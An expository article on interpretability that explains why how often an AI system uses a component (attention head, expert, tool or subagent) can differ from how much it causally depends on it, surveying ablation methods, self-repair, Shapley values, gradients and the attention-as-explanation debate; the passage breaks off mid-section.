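# When usage frequency misleads about which components an AI system depends on

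## What it means to use a component and to depend on it

A large AI system has many components, and it uses some more than others on any given input. The usage of a component is how often, or with how much weight, the system selects it, attends to it or calls it. Dependence, also known as causal necessity, is how much a stated outcome changes when someone removes the component. Usage is easy to measure because the system produces the figures as it runs, and an engineer only has to add them up. Measuring dependence requires an experiment in which someone removes the component, runs the system again and compares the outcomes.

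Because usage is easier to measure than dependence, people are tempted to treat it as an estimate of dependence. Engineers who want a smaller model often rank its parts by how much the model uses them, delete the lowest-ranked and retrain what is left. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, describe this procedure as standard for one family of models. The habit is older in the study of attention. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how early researchers assumed, mostly without stating it, that the words a model attends to strongly are the words that matter for its decision. Usage and dependence sometimes agree, but usage logs don't contain the quantities that determine whether they agree in a particular system.

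### Four kinds of component

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a head's basic job as moving information from one token's position to another's. For each position i, the head computes an attention weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head then computes the sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from the content at position j. It multiplies this sum by one more matrix and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

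An attention head runs on every input, so a count of how often each head runs would give the same figure for all of them. Researchers instead measure the attention weight a head places on particular positions, or count how often the head shows a recognisable pattern, such as linking a verb to its object. Attention weight describes how a head treats a position, not how much the model uses the head. It is also only one factor in the product Aᵢⱼvⱼ, so a position can take most of the weight and still contribute almost nothing if its vⱼ is close to zero.

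Experts, by contrast, are idle most of the time. In a mixture-of-experts layer, N separate networks, the experts, take the place of the single feed-forward network of an ordinary layer. A router, itself a small network, takes the current token's vector x and computes a routing weight gᵢ(x) for every expert i. Only the k experts with the largest weights run, and the output of the layer is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts,

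where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. OLMoE, an open model that Engmann and colleagues examine, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and runs eight of them per token. The plainest count is the utilization rate, the share of tokens on which an expert runs. People who shrink these models also look at the average routing weight an expert receives when it is active, and at the size and spread of its activations. *MC#* (2025), a paper on compressing such models, multiplies frequency by average routing weight, each raised to an adjustable power, on the grounds that frequency alone may overlook experts that run less often.

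A tool is a program outside the model that the model can invoke by writing a structured request. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives database queries, calls to other services and computations as examples. It describes tools as model-controlled, meaning that a call happens because the model's output contains one, without a user having to ask for it. Usage can then be measured by counting the calls in a log. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports such a count for Claude Code, a coding agent with dozens of built-in tools. One tool, AgentTool, made up 50.4% of all calls. Fetching web pages made up 22.1%, reading files 10.6%, writing files 8.9%, and everything else the remaining 8%.

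AgentTool starts subagents, so half of that log is about the fourth kind of component. A subagent is a model instance with its own role in a system of several. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and context window (the text the model has in front of it), and each delegation appears in the transcript as a tool call. The agent that assigns the work is the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review in which an orchestrator sends checks for security holes, test coverage, style and architecture to separate specialised subagents and merges the results. One can measure a subagent's use by counting the delegations to it or the tokens it consumes. The orchestrator is in the same position as an attention head, because it runs on every task.

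### What a dependence figure is relative to

Measuring dependence on a component requires choosing an outcome, a set of inputs and a way of removing the component. Engmann and colleagues use the model's loss on the next token as the outcome. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For inputs, they sample token positions from a standard collection of Wikipedia text. To remove an expert, they replace its output with zero at one position. The dependence on that expert at that position is the loss without it minus the loss with it, so a positive number means the expert lowered the loss.

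Changing any of these choices can change the number. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, define an agent's score in a multi-agent system relative to one specified question, not as a universal measure of its importance. In a medical system they audit, agents that raise diagnostic accuracy may lower the score for ethical behaviour, so the same agent can look valuable or harmful depending on which outcome is measured. The method of removal matters as much. Deleting an orchestrator may stop the whole system, which mixes up what the orchestrator contributed to the task with the fact that nothing runs without one. Keeping its role but swapping in a different underlying model is also an intervention, and a sensible one, but it measures the effect of a substitution.

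Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching experiments support claims only about behaviour on the prompts used in them. A component that does nothing for questions about geography may be indispensable for arithmetic. The claim that "the model depends on expert 17" is therefore of little use without a description of the prompts tested.

These experiments are called ablations. They replace a component's output with zero, an average or some other value, and different replacements can give different results. All of them test necessity, which is whether the outcome depends on having the component. Sufficiency is the converse property, that the component can produce the outcome without the rest. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of proteins, tests sufficiency by zeroing everything except a chosen subset of components and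 checking whether the outcome remains.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In both, an output C depends on components A and B. If C needs both (an AND gate), each is necessary but not sufficient, because removing either one breaks the behaviour but neither can produce it alone. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), each is sufficient but not necessary, because either can produce the behaviour alone and removing just one changes nothing. OR gates also occur in transformers, where researchers have found backup heads that take over a task when another head drops out.

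The OR gate is hard to summarize with a single number. Both components may be active on every input, so their usage is as high as it can be, but the dependence on each is zero when measured one at a time. Removing both eliminates the outcome. A low dependence figure therefore means that the system can do without that component while everything else stays in place. The component may still contribute to the outcome, and removing several such components at once may break the system.

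### Observation and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) labels seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung covers associations, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease, which can be learned from records of past patients. The second covers interventions, such as whether taking aspirin will make a headache go away. The third covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened otherwise on one occasion, such as whether yesterday's headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Whether a system depends on a component is a question about intervention, but usage counts only record what the system did when nobody interfered with it.

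Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to research on the insides of language models. Their rule is that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the rung above. The rule rests on a theorem summarised in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025). According to the theorem, data from a lower rung almost never determine the answers to questions on a higher one, so answering an interventional question generally requires interventional data.

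Suppose that an orchestrator calls two subagents on every task, and both return reports of the same length. One can open the customer's file, which no other part of the system can do. The other repeats what the orchestrator could have worked out itself. Their call counts and token counts are identical, however many tasks are counted, but only removing the first would do any damage. Someone who already knew which subagent could open the file could predict this without removing either one. Observation can therefore sometimes stand in for intervention when it is combined with knowledge of how the system works.

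In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods supported. They attribute this largely to unsettled vocabulary, since readers can take a verb like "encodes" to mean either a correlation or a mechanism.

The average effect of an ablation over a set of prompts is an interventional quantity, while the claim that a component was necessary for one particular answer is counterfactual. Averages are safer to use for most purposes. A counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed when the component is removed. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) notes that nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person, so in medicine the counterfactual is out of reach in principle. With a neural network, an experimenter can run the same input twice, once with the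 component and once without. The comparison is noisier for agents, because two runs on the same task can differ by chance.

### How the two quantities relate

Take a set of cases, where a case is one input, one task or, for an expert, one token. Let u be the share of cases in which the intact system uses the component. Let e, the conditional effect, be the change that removal causes, averaged over only those cases. And let a be the average change that removal causes in the remaining cases, where the system did not use the component. The overall dependence D is then

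D = u·e + (1 − u)·a.

The identity is exact, since it only splits an average into two groups. A log supplies u. Both e and a come from intervention.

Statisticians use a closely related formula. *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights* (2022) gives the average effect of a treatment as ATE = p·ATT + (1 − p)·ATC, where p is the share of people who received the treatment, ATT is the average effect among them, and ATC is the average effect among those who did not. The arithmetic carries over, and so does most of the interpretation. The difference is that ATC describes what the treatment would do for people who did not get it, while the term a describes what happens in idle cases when the component is removed, not what would happen if the system were forced to use it there.

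In an invented example, an office agent calls a formatting tool on 90% of tasks and a tool for restoring deleted files on 2%. The outcome is the number of minutes a person spends fixing things afterwards. Removing the formatter adds 0.1 minutes to each task where the agent would have called it, and removing the restoring tool adds 20 minutes to each task where the agent would have used it. If a = 0 for both, the dependence on the formatter is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 minutes per task, and the dependence on the restoring tool is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 minutes per task. The agent calls the formatter 45 times as often, but losing the restoring tool would add more than four times as many minutes of fixing.

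The order flips because the conditional effects differ by a factor of 200, while usage differs by a factor of only 45. In general, if a is negligible and removal does harm on average, ranking two components by usage gives the right order unless the less-used one has the larger conditional effect, by a ratio greater than the ratio of their usage. Usage is therefore a good guide when e varies little between components, and a better one when e rises with u. It is a worse guide when e falls as u rises, and if e is proportional to 1/u, every component has the same D and a ranking by usage is meaningless. Both patterns are easy to imagine. A well-trained agent might call a tool often because the tool helps a great deal, so that e rises with u. It might also keep certain tools for emergencies, so that e falls as u rises.

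The condition that a be small should be questioned more than it usually is, because a has almost all the weight in D when a component is rarely used. At u = 0.02, an average change of 0.41 minutes in the idle cases would add as much to D as the entire 20 minutes in the cases of use. For experts, a is exactly zero in one setting: the experimenter removes an expert at a single token and looks only at the output for that token. An idle expert contributes no term to the sum there. If the experimenter removes the expert throughout a text, a is no longer guaranteed to be zero, because the expert's absence at earlier tokens changes the information that later tokens receive through attention.

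There is no such guarantee for tools, because a model needs a tool's description in its prompt to be able to call it, and the description is there whether or not the model makes a call. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 500 questions that needed no tool. It answered 99.4% correctly with no tool available and 23.4% with a related but unnecessary tool available, which it called in 7.8% of trials. Even if every call had caused a wrong answer, calls would explain fewer than 8 of the 76 points lost, so at least 68 come from trials in which the model didn't call the tool. In the identity, *D* is large and negative, meaning that removing the tool helps, and nearly all of it comes from *a*.

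Some engineers who compress models have in effect tried to estimate u·e. *MoPEQ* (2025), on storing experts at reduced numerical precision, observes that a model may seldom activate an expert to which it is highly sensitive, and scores each expert by frequency times sensitivity. Sensitivity here means the curvature of the loss as the expert's weights change slightly. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) studies systems that choose among several whole models. It measures how far small changes in each model's representation shift the choice, and concludes that heavy routing to a model does not by itself imply importance. These scores improve on a bare count, but the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of removal. The *MoPEQ* formula also rescales frequency so that the least-used expert gets exactly zero. That expert's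 score is then zero however sensitive the model is to it, even though the sensitivity term was meant to catch rarely used experts to which the model is sensitive.

How often a system uses a component can differ from how much it depends on it in five ways, each reflected in the identity. First, components can be redundant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when two agents supply the same critical input, either can cover for the other's removal. Both then have a small e, however often the system calls them. Second, a component can be used rarely but decisively, like the restoring tool, which has a small u and a very large e. Third, designers may force use to be even, as when training pushes a router to spread tokens across its experts, so u barely differs between components and can hardly rank them. Fourth, use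 can contribute nothing, with e near zero because the system would have reached the same result anyway. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote code to reload and display an image it already had, then answered a question that a text-only reasoner with no tools also got right. Fifth, a component can change the outcome without being used, just by being available. The whole effect is then in a, about which a usage log contains no information.

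## Measuring dependence by removing components

Measuring e or a, the two effects in the identity, requires an ablation. Later layers of a neural network compute on whatever vector a component outputs, so the experimenter has to replace that output rather than simply remove the component. The choice of replacement partly determines what the experiment measures.

### What to put in its place

Whatever the replacement values, the experimenter runs the model twice on the same input and overwrites the component's output in the second run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered output.

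The simplest way to remove a component is to replace its output with zeros. Pruning a component without retraining the rest has the same effect, so zeroing is the right measurement for deciding whether to do that. It is a worse measure of how much the model relies on the information a component supplies. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset. If one entry of a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, only the variation around 10 carries information about the input, but zeroing removes the 10 as well. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that a zero can also be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal itself. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing was so disruptive that the researchers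 had to keep more components to preserve performance. Their explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers.

Zeroing is sometimes the milder choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting units to zero in image-recognition networks did much less damage than setting them to their average. A plausible reason is that many units in such networks are at zero on most inputs, which would make zero a more typical value than the average.

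Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. They took their averages from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. In the original sentences one name always occurs twice, which helps to solve the task, and averaging over them would have preserved that information. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so it doesn't measure dependence on what stays constant. The average may also be a value that the component never produces. For example, if a component outputs only +1 or −1, about equally often, its average is close to 0.

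Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another input. The replacement is a value that really occurs, but it may not fit with the rest of the computation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablated model can reach a combination of internal values that no input would produce. The copied value also carries information from the other input. If a head that carried "Mary" now carries "Susan", the measured effect includes the harm done by the wrong name.

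*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes optimal ablation as replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's loss. By construction, this does no more damage than zero or mean ablation on the same data, so it estimates how well the model could do if the component stopped responding to the input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) classifies adding random noise as only a partial ablation, because some of the original information survives.

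Attention weights and routing weights are shares of a fixed total, so an experimenter can also remove an option by masking it, which means forbidding it and rescaling the others so that they add up to 1 again. In the notation of the previous section, zeroing position j's contribution leaves the sum of the other terms Aᵢₖvₖ, and masking position j leaves the same sum divided by 1 − Aᵢⱼ. Zeroing measures the effect of losing what the position supplied, while masking also includes the effect of giving its share to the others. With a router, masking an expert before the selection also brings in the next-ranked expert, so the measured effect is the difference between the removed expert and its replacement. Rescaling can have a large effect by itself. If one position holds 0.9 of the weight and its vector is almost zero, zeroing it changes almost nothing, but masking it multiplies every other contribution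 by ten.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts several of these methods on one scale. In its experiments, models judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. Suppose a component's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2. The paper defines the dose λ as +1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. Setting the activation to 0 gives λ = −2, which inserts a double-strength signal for "false" instead of just removing the signal for "true". If the activations are 3 and 2, setting the activation to 0 gives λ = −5. Zeroing the component on every prompt therefore applies a dose that varies between prompts and that the experimenter didn't choose. Mean ablation sets the activation near the midpoint on average, but the value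 can be far from the midpoint for individual pairs.

### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

These measurements assume that the code removes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Within a layer, the heads' outputs lie side by side in one long vector. A matrix then multiplies that vector, mixing every head's output into every entry of the result. The program zeroed one head's entries after this multiplication, when those positions no longer belonged to any particular head. Huang's corrected version zeroes the head's entries before the multiplication.

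Huang tested both versions on a copying task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. With each version, Huang removed the 144 heads one at a time and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right word. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no overlap. The faulty version still produces a complete ranking, so a reader who saw only the ranking would have no reason to suspect an error.

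Huang also examined which outcome to measure. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, so its accuracy could fall there, but accuracy doesn't reflect a loss of confidence too small to change the answer. Log-probability has neither problem, so the audit relies on it.

Removing any head may do some harm, so an effect also needs a baseline. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. No random set of either kind reached 0.412.

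The chosen heads clearly matter to GPT-2 small, but the audit does not establish that they matter to copying in particular. Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition problems from its effect on copying. The difference was larger for the chosen heads than for random ones, but not reliably so (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a rerun with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274). The chosen heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test. Four of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where damage can spread to almost everything the model does. Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the 0.412 may arise because zeros are unusual values for the model.

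### Self-repair

A correct ablation can also show a surprisingly small effect because the rest of the model compensates for the removal. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where they had found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads that normally did not copy the name began to do so. They called these backup name movers. They also found heads that write against the right name, called negative name movers.

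*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that backups can arise without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout was a suspected cause because it favors networks with spare components. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They removed whole attention layers by resampling, and drew replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect varied greatly from one replacement to the next.

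They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit (the score a model gives each token before converting scores to probabilities) while everything else stays fixed. The total effect, which an ablation measures, is how much the logit changes when later layers can respond. At most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also break whatever depends on it. A later attention layer increased its contribution after the removal, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

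Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of the model Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the prediction improved without the head. They attributed perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, in which a transformer divides the running total of its components' outputs by a measure of that total's size before computing its logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the division magnifies everything that is left, even if no other component changes its own output.

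Ahmad and colleagues argue that the rest has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In four models, they varied the dose λ given to the one or two neurons that mainly carry the verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later units (mostly individual neurons and similar components) supported that verdict. For 68 of the units, the support followed a straight line, own + γλ, where own is the unit's baseline and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68. These units oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, so they oppose it less when it weakens. On this account, much of what looks like a reaction to damage was already present in the undamaged model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, they found that each layer tends to reverse part of what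 the previous layer wrote, even without ablation.

The evidence does not yet show that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of verdict and the name task in GPT-2 small. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on the name task into parts. When they zeroed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker opposition from known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of that, and a net change in all the other components accounted for 0.51. The 0.51 could include both newly active backups and further weakening of opposition, which the analysis does not separate.

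Gupta and colleagues also found that repair shrinks as models grow. They compared six Pythia models after removing heads worth 0.5 logits from each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the entire loss. The largest, with 12 billion, was still down about 0.38 logits. The comparison covers only one task, but it is reason enough not to apply a dependence figure from a small model to a large one.

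Whether self-repair makes an ablation result wrong depends on what the result is used to claim. In the example of the head that contributes 0.5, the loss of 0.2 correctly measures the effect of removing the head, which is what an engineer needs to know when deciding what to prune. But it is a poor estimate of what the head does in a normal run, so a researcher tracing how the model arrives at its answer needs the 0.5 instead.

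### Removing components one at a time or together

Backups are redundant, like the inputs to the OR gate described earlier, because either A or B is enough for the system to work. The outcome is 1 if the system works and 0 if it fails. Leave-one-out removes each component alone from the full system and measures how much the outcome drops. The drop is 0 for A and 0 for B, but removing both gives a drop of 1.

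The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, was designed for dividing credit in such cases. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the components one by one to an empty system. If A is added first, A gets 1 and B gets 0, and the reverse holds if B is added first, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The values always add up to the difference between the full system and the empty one, which leave-one-out does not guarantee.

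But the Shapley value has a blind spot of its own, which appears when the same calculation is run on other arrangements.

| How the outcome depends on A and B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

All three systems have the same Shapley values, even though losing A is harmless in one and makes another fail. The Shapley value divides credit fairly among the components but doesn't predict what removing one will do. Redundancy also dilutes it, so if a hundred interchangeable components can each do the job alone, each gets 0.01. Computing it exactly takes a lot of computation because n components have 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice people sample some of the orders. Many of the subsets also leave out most of the model, which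 takes it very far from normal operation. Anyone who scores the agents in a multi-agent system faces the same choice between the two measures.

Some real models have this much redundancy. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the name task in GPT-2 small, where the right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing the three name movers reduced that lead by only 0.28 logits. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also proves that tests on the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that does nothing, because both can have the same activation, the same gradient and zero effect when removed alone.

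Their remedy is to measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the full model and once with the main components already removed, and to rank candidates by how much the effect grows. They scored the rankings by the probability that a real backup head ranks above another head, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.603 and the two-stage method scored 0.941. The number of runs grows with the number of candidates rather than the number of subsets. However, the method requires knowing which components to remove first. When the researchers started by removing a different set of three heads, which caused similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

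### Gradients as a cheap substitute

Ablation requires at least one extra run per component. Computing gradients takes much less compute, because a single backward pass through the network gives one for every component. Suppose a component's output is multiplied by a number z, where z = 1 is normal operation and z = 0 removes the component. If f(z) is the outcome, ablation measures f(1) − f(0). The gradient is the slope of f at z = 1, which is the change in the outcome per unit of z for a very small change in z. The two agree if f is a straight line.

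A component's gradient can differ greatly from the effect of removing it when the output depends nonlinearly on the component. Suppose the probability of the right answer is f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(5−10z)), where z scales the component from 0 (removed) to 1 (intact). Removing the component lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.007, a drop of 0.987. The slope at z = 1 is only 0.066, because the probability is already so close to 1 that a small change in z makes little difference. With a different curve, the slope can overstate the effect of removal. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, not how much the system uses a component or what happens without it, so a component can run on every token and have a gradient of zero.

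Gong and colleagues found that the best gradient-based score computed on the intact model reached 0.665 at finding the backups, slightly better than single ablation. When they computed a gradient score before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, it reached 0.938, almost the same as the difference computed with ablation. At least for this task, the main weakness of the gradient scores was that they were computed only on the intact model, and removing components one at a time has the same weakness.

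### What an average hides

A dependence figure is usually an average over many inputs, and very different components can have the same average. For example, removing one component might lower the log-probability of the right token by 0.005 everywhere, while removing another lowers it by 5 on one token in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere. Both average 0.005, but on that one token the second removal cuts the probability of the right answer to less than 1% of what it was. The average can also be zero when a component helps on half the inputs and harms the other half by the same amount.

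The second component's effects are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total. Rushing and Nanda similarly found that attention heads had large direct effects on few tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Researchers have also found a heavy tail among OLMoE's experts. Reporting the largest effects, or a high percentile, next to the mean is a natural precaution.

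Removing components only helps if the test set includes the important cases. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring proper nesting. The researchers kept strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the first rule, for testing. They then forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, which removes whatever pattern it had learned. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar kinds of string. The effects on the new kind were substantial, and across models they were only weakly correlated with the effects on familiar kinds (0.24). These are toy models, but they show how an ablation can have almost no effect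 on ordinary inputs and a large effect on unusual ones.

Removing a component from a trained model is also different from training the model without it. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. The decline begins at about the time specialised attention heads form. Removing such heads one at a time gave mixed results, but discouraging them from forming during training reduced the decline. This suggests that the heads had altered what the model learned afterwards, which removing them from the finished model cannot undo.

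### The microprocessor objection

The best-known argument against reading too much into removal experiments comes from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what brain regions do from the effects of damage. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this method on a system that people already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one by one while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nearly half of the removals stopped all three games, and about as many had no effect. The rest affected only some of the games.

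The chip's transistors make up circuits for simple operations such as addition, which any program may use. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that one was if removing it stopped only that game. The lesion results were accurate and complete, but they showed very little about how the chip works.

The objection doesn't invalidate the measurements. Donkey Kong does fail without that transistor, so anyone who needs the game to run has a reason to protect it. The mistake is to conclude that the transistor is for Donkey Kong, which dependence, as defined here, does not imply. Huang's comparison with addition problems gives only limited protection against this mistake. A transistor whose removal stops one game out of three might stop hundreds out of a thousand, and a head that passes a comparison with one other task may still be necessary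 for many untested tasks.

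## Attention weights and attention heads

The debate over whether a model depends most on the components it uses most began with attention, in models simpler than transformers. A typical text classifier of the late 2010s read a document with a recurrent network, which processes words in order and produces a vector for each position. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of those vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often highlighted the heavily weighted words in the document and presented them as an explanation of the prediction.

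### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran two tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, gradients and leave-one-out, and found that the weights often had little relation to either. They also kept a trained model fixed and overwrote its attention weights, first by shuffling them and then by searching for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. Such weights were easy to find. They argued that if two completely different sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither can be considered the reason for it.

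Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each document, so they had not shown that any one trained model would produce them. Alternative weights were also easy to find. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens, so for a review of that length the search could adjust 179 weights and had to keep only one output unchanged.

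Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They first trained classifiers whose attention was fixed to be uniform. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so learning the weights had added almost nothing there. For detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then retrained the same classifier from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate changes, and found that they varied a lot for some classes of document.

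In the third test, they used the recurrent classifier's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the classifier's weights. Finally, they trained whole models that reproduced the classifier's predictions with different weights, though these weights could not be made to differ as much from the originals as in Jain and Wallace's search. On three of the four tasks, the simple model did much worse with the new weights than with the originals, scoring 0.503 on diabetes.

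These results are compatible. The alternative weights are evidence that a prediction can stay about the same when attention changes a lot. The simple model's scores are evidence that learned weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But a word can be useful for a task without the classifier depending on it, for example when the next sentence makes the same point. The comparison with leave-one-out came closest to measuring dependence, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute it.

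Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, measured dependence more directly. They masked items in the last attention layer of classifiers that assign topics to questions or ratings to reviews. Removing the item with the highest weight almost always changed the output more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. The sizes of the weights were less informative than this ranking. Even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the great majority of documents, removing the top item left the predicted class unchanged.

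They then removed items in order of weight until the predicted class changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. They tested 16 models that mix information between positions before the attention layer. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the weight order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

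In models that did not mix information across positions before the attention layer, however, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. A plausible reason for the difference is that a recurrent network spreads information about each word across the vectors at many positions. The vector at "excellent" also describes the surrounding words, and their vectors also describe "excellent", so masking one position removes little information that is not available elsewhere. Transformers mix information across positions in every layer, which is a reason to expect the same problem in them, although Serrano and Smith did not test any.

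How well attention explains a model's output also depends on the task. According to *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), Vashishth and colleagues concluded in a 2019 study that attention is a poor explanation in text classification, where models hardly need it, but a usable one in translation, where they do.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a result similar to those of the early experiments, this time in a language model told not to use a certain word. On the prompts that pushed hardest towards the forbidden word, its tokens received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages therefore don't show why the model complied in some cases and not in others.

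### What the weight multiplies

Part of the mismatch arises because a position's contribution depends on more than its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measures the length of the whole contribution, Aᵢⱼf(xⱼ), where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector from position j after the head's last matrix has transformed it.

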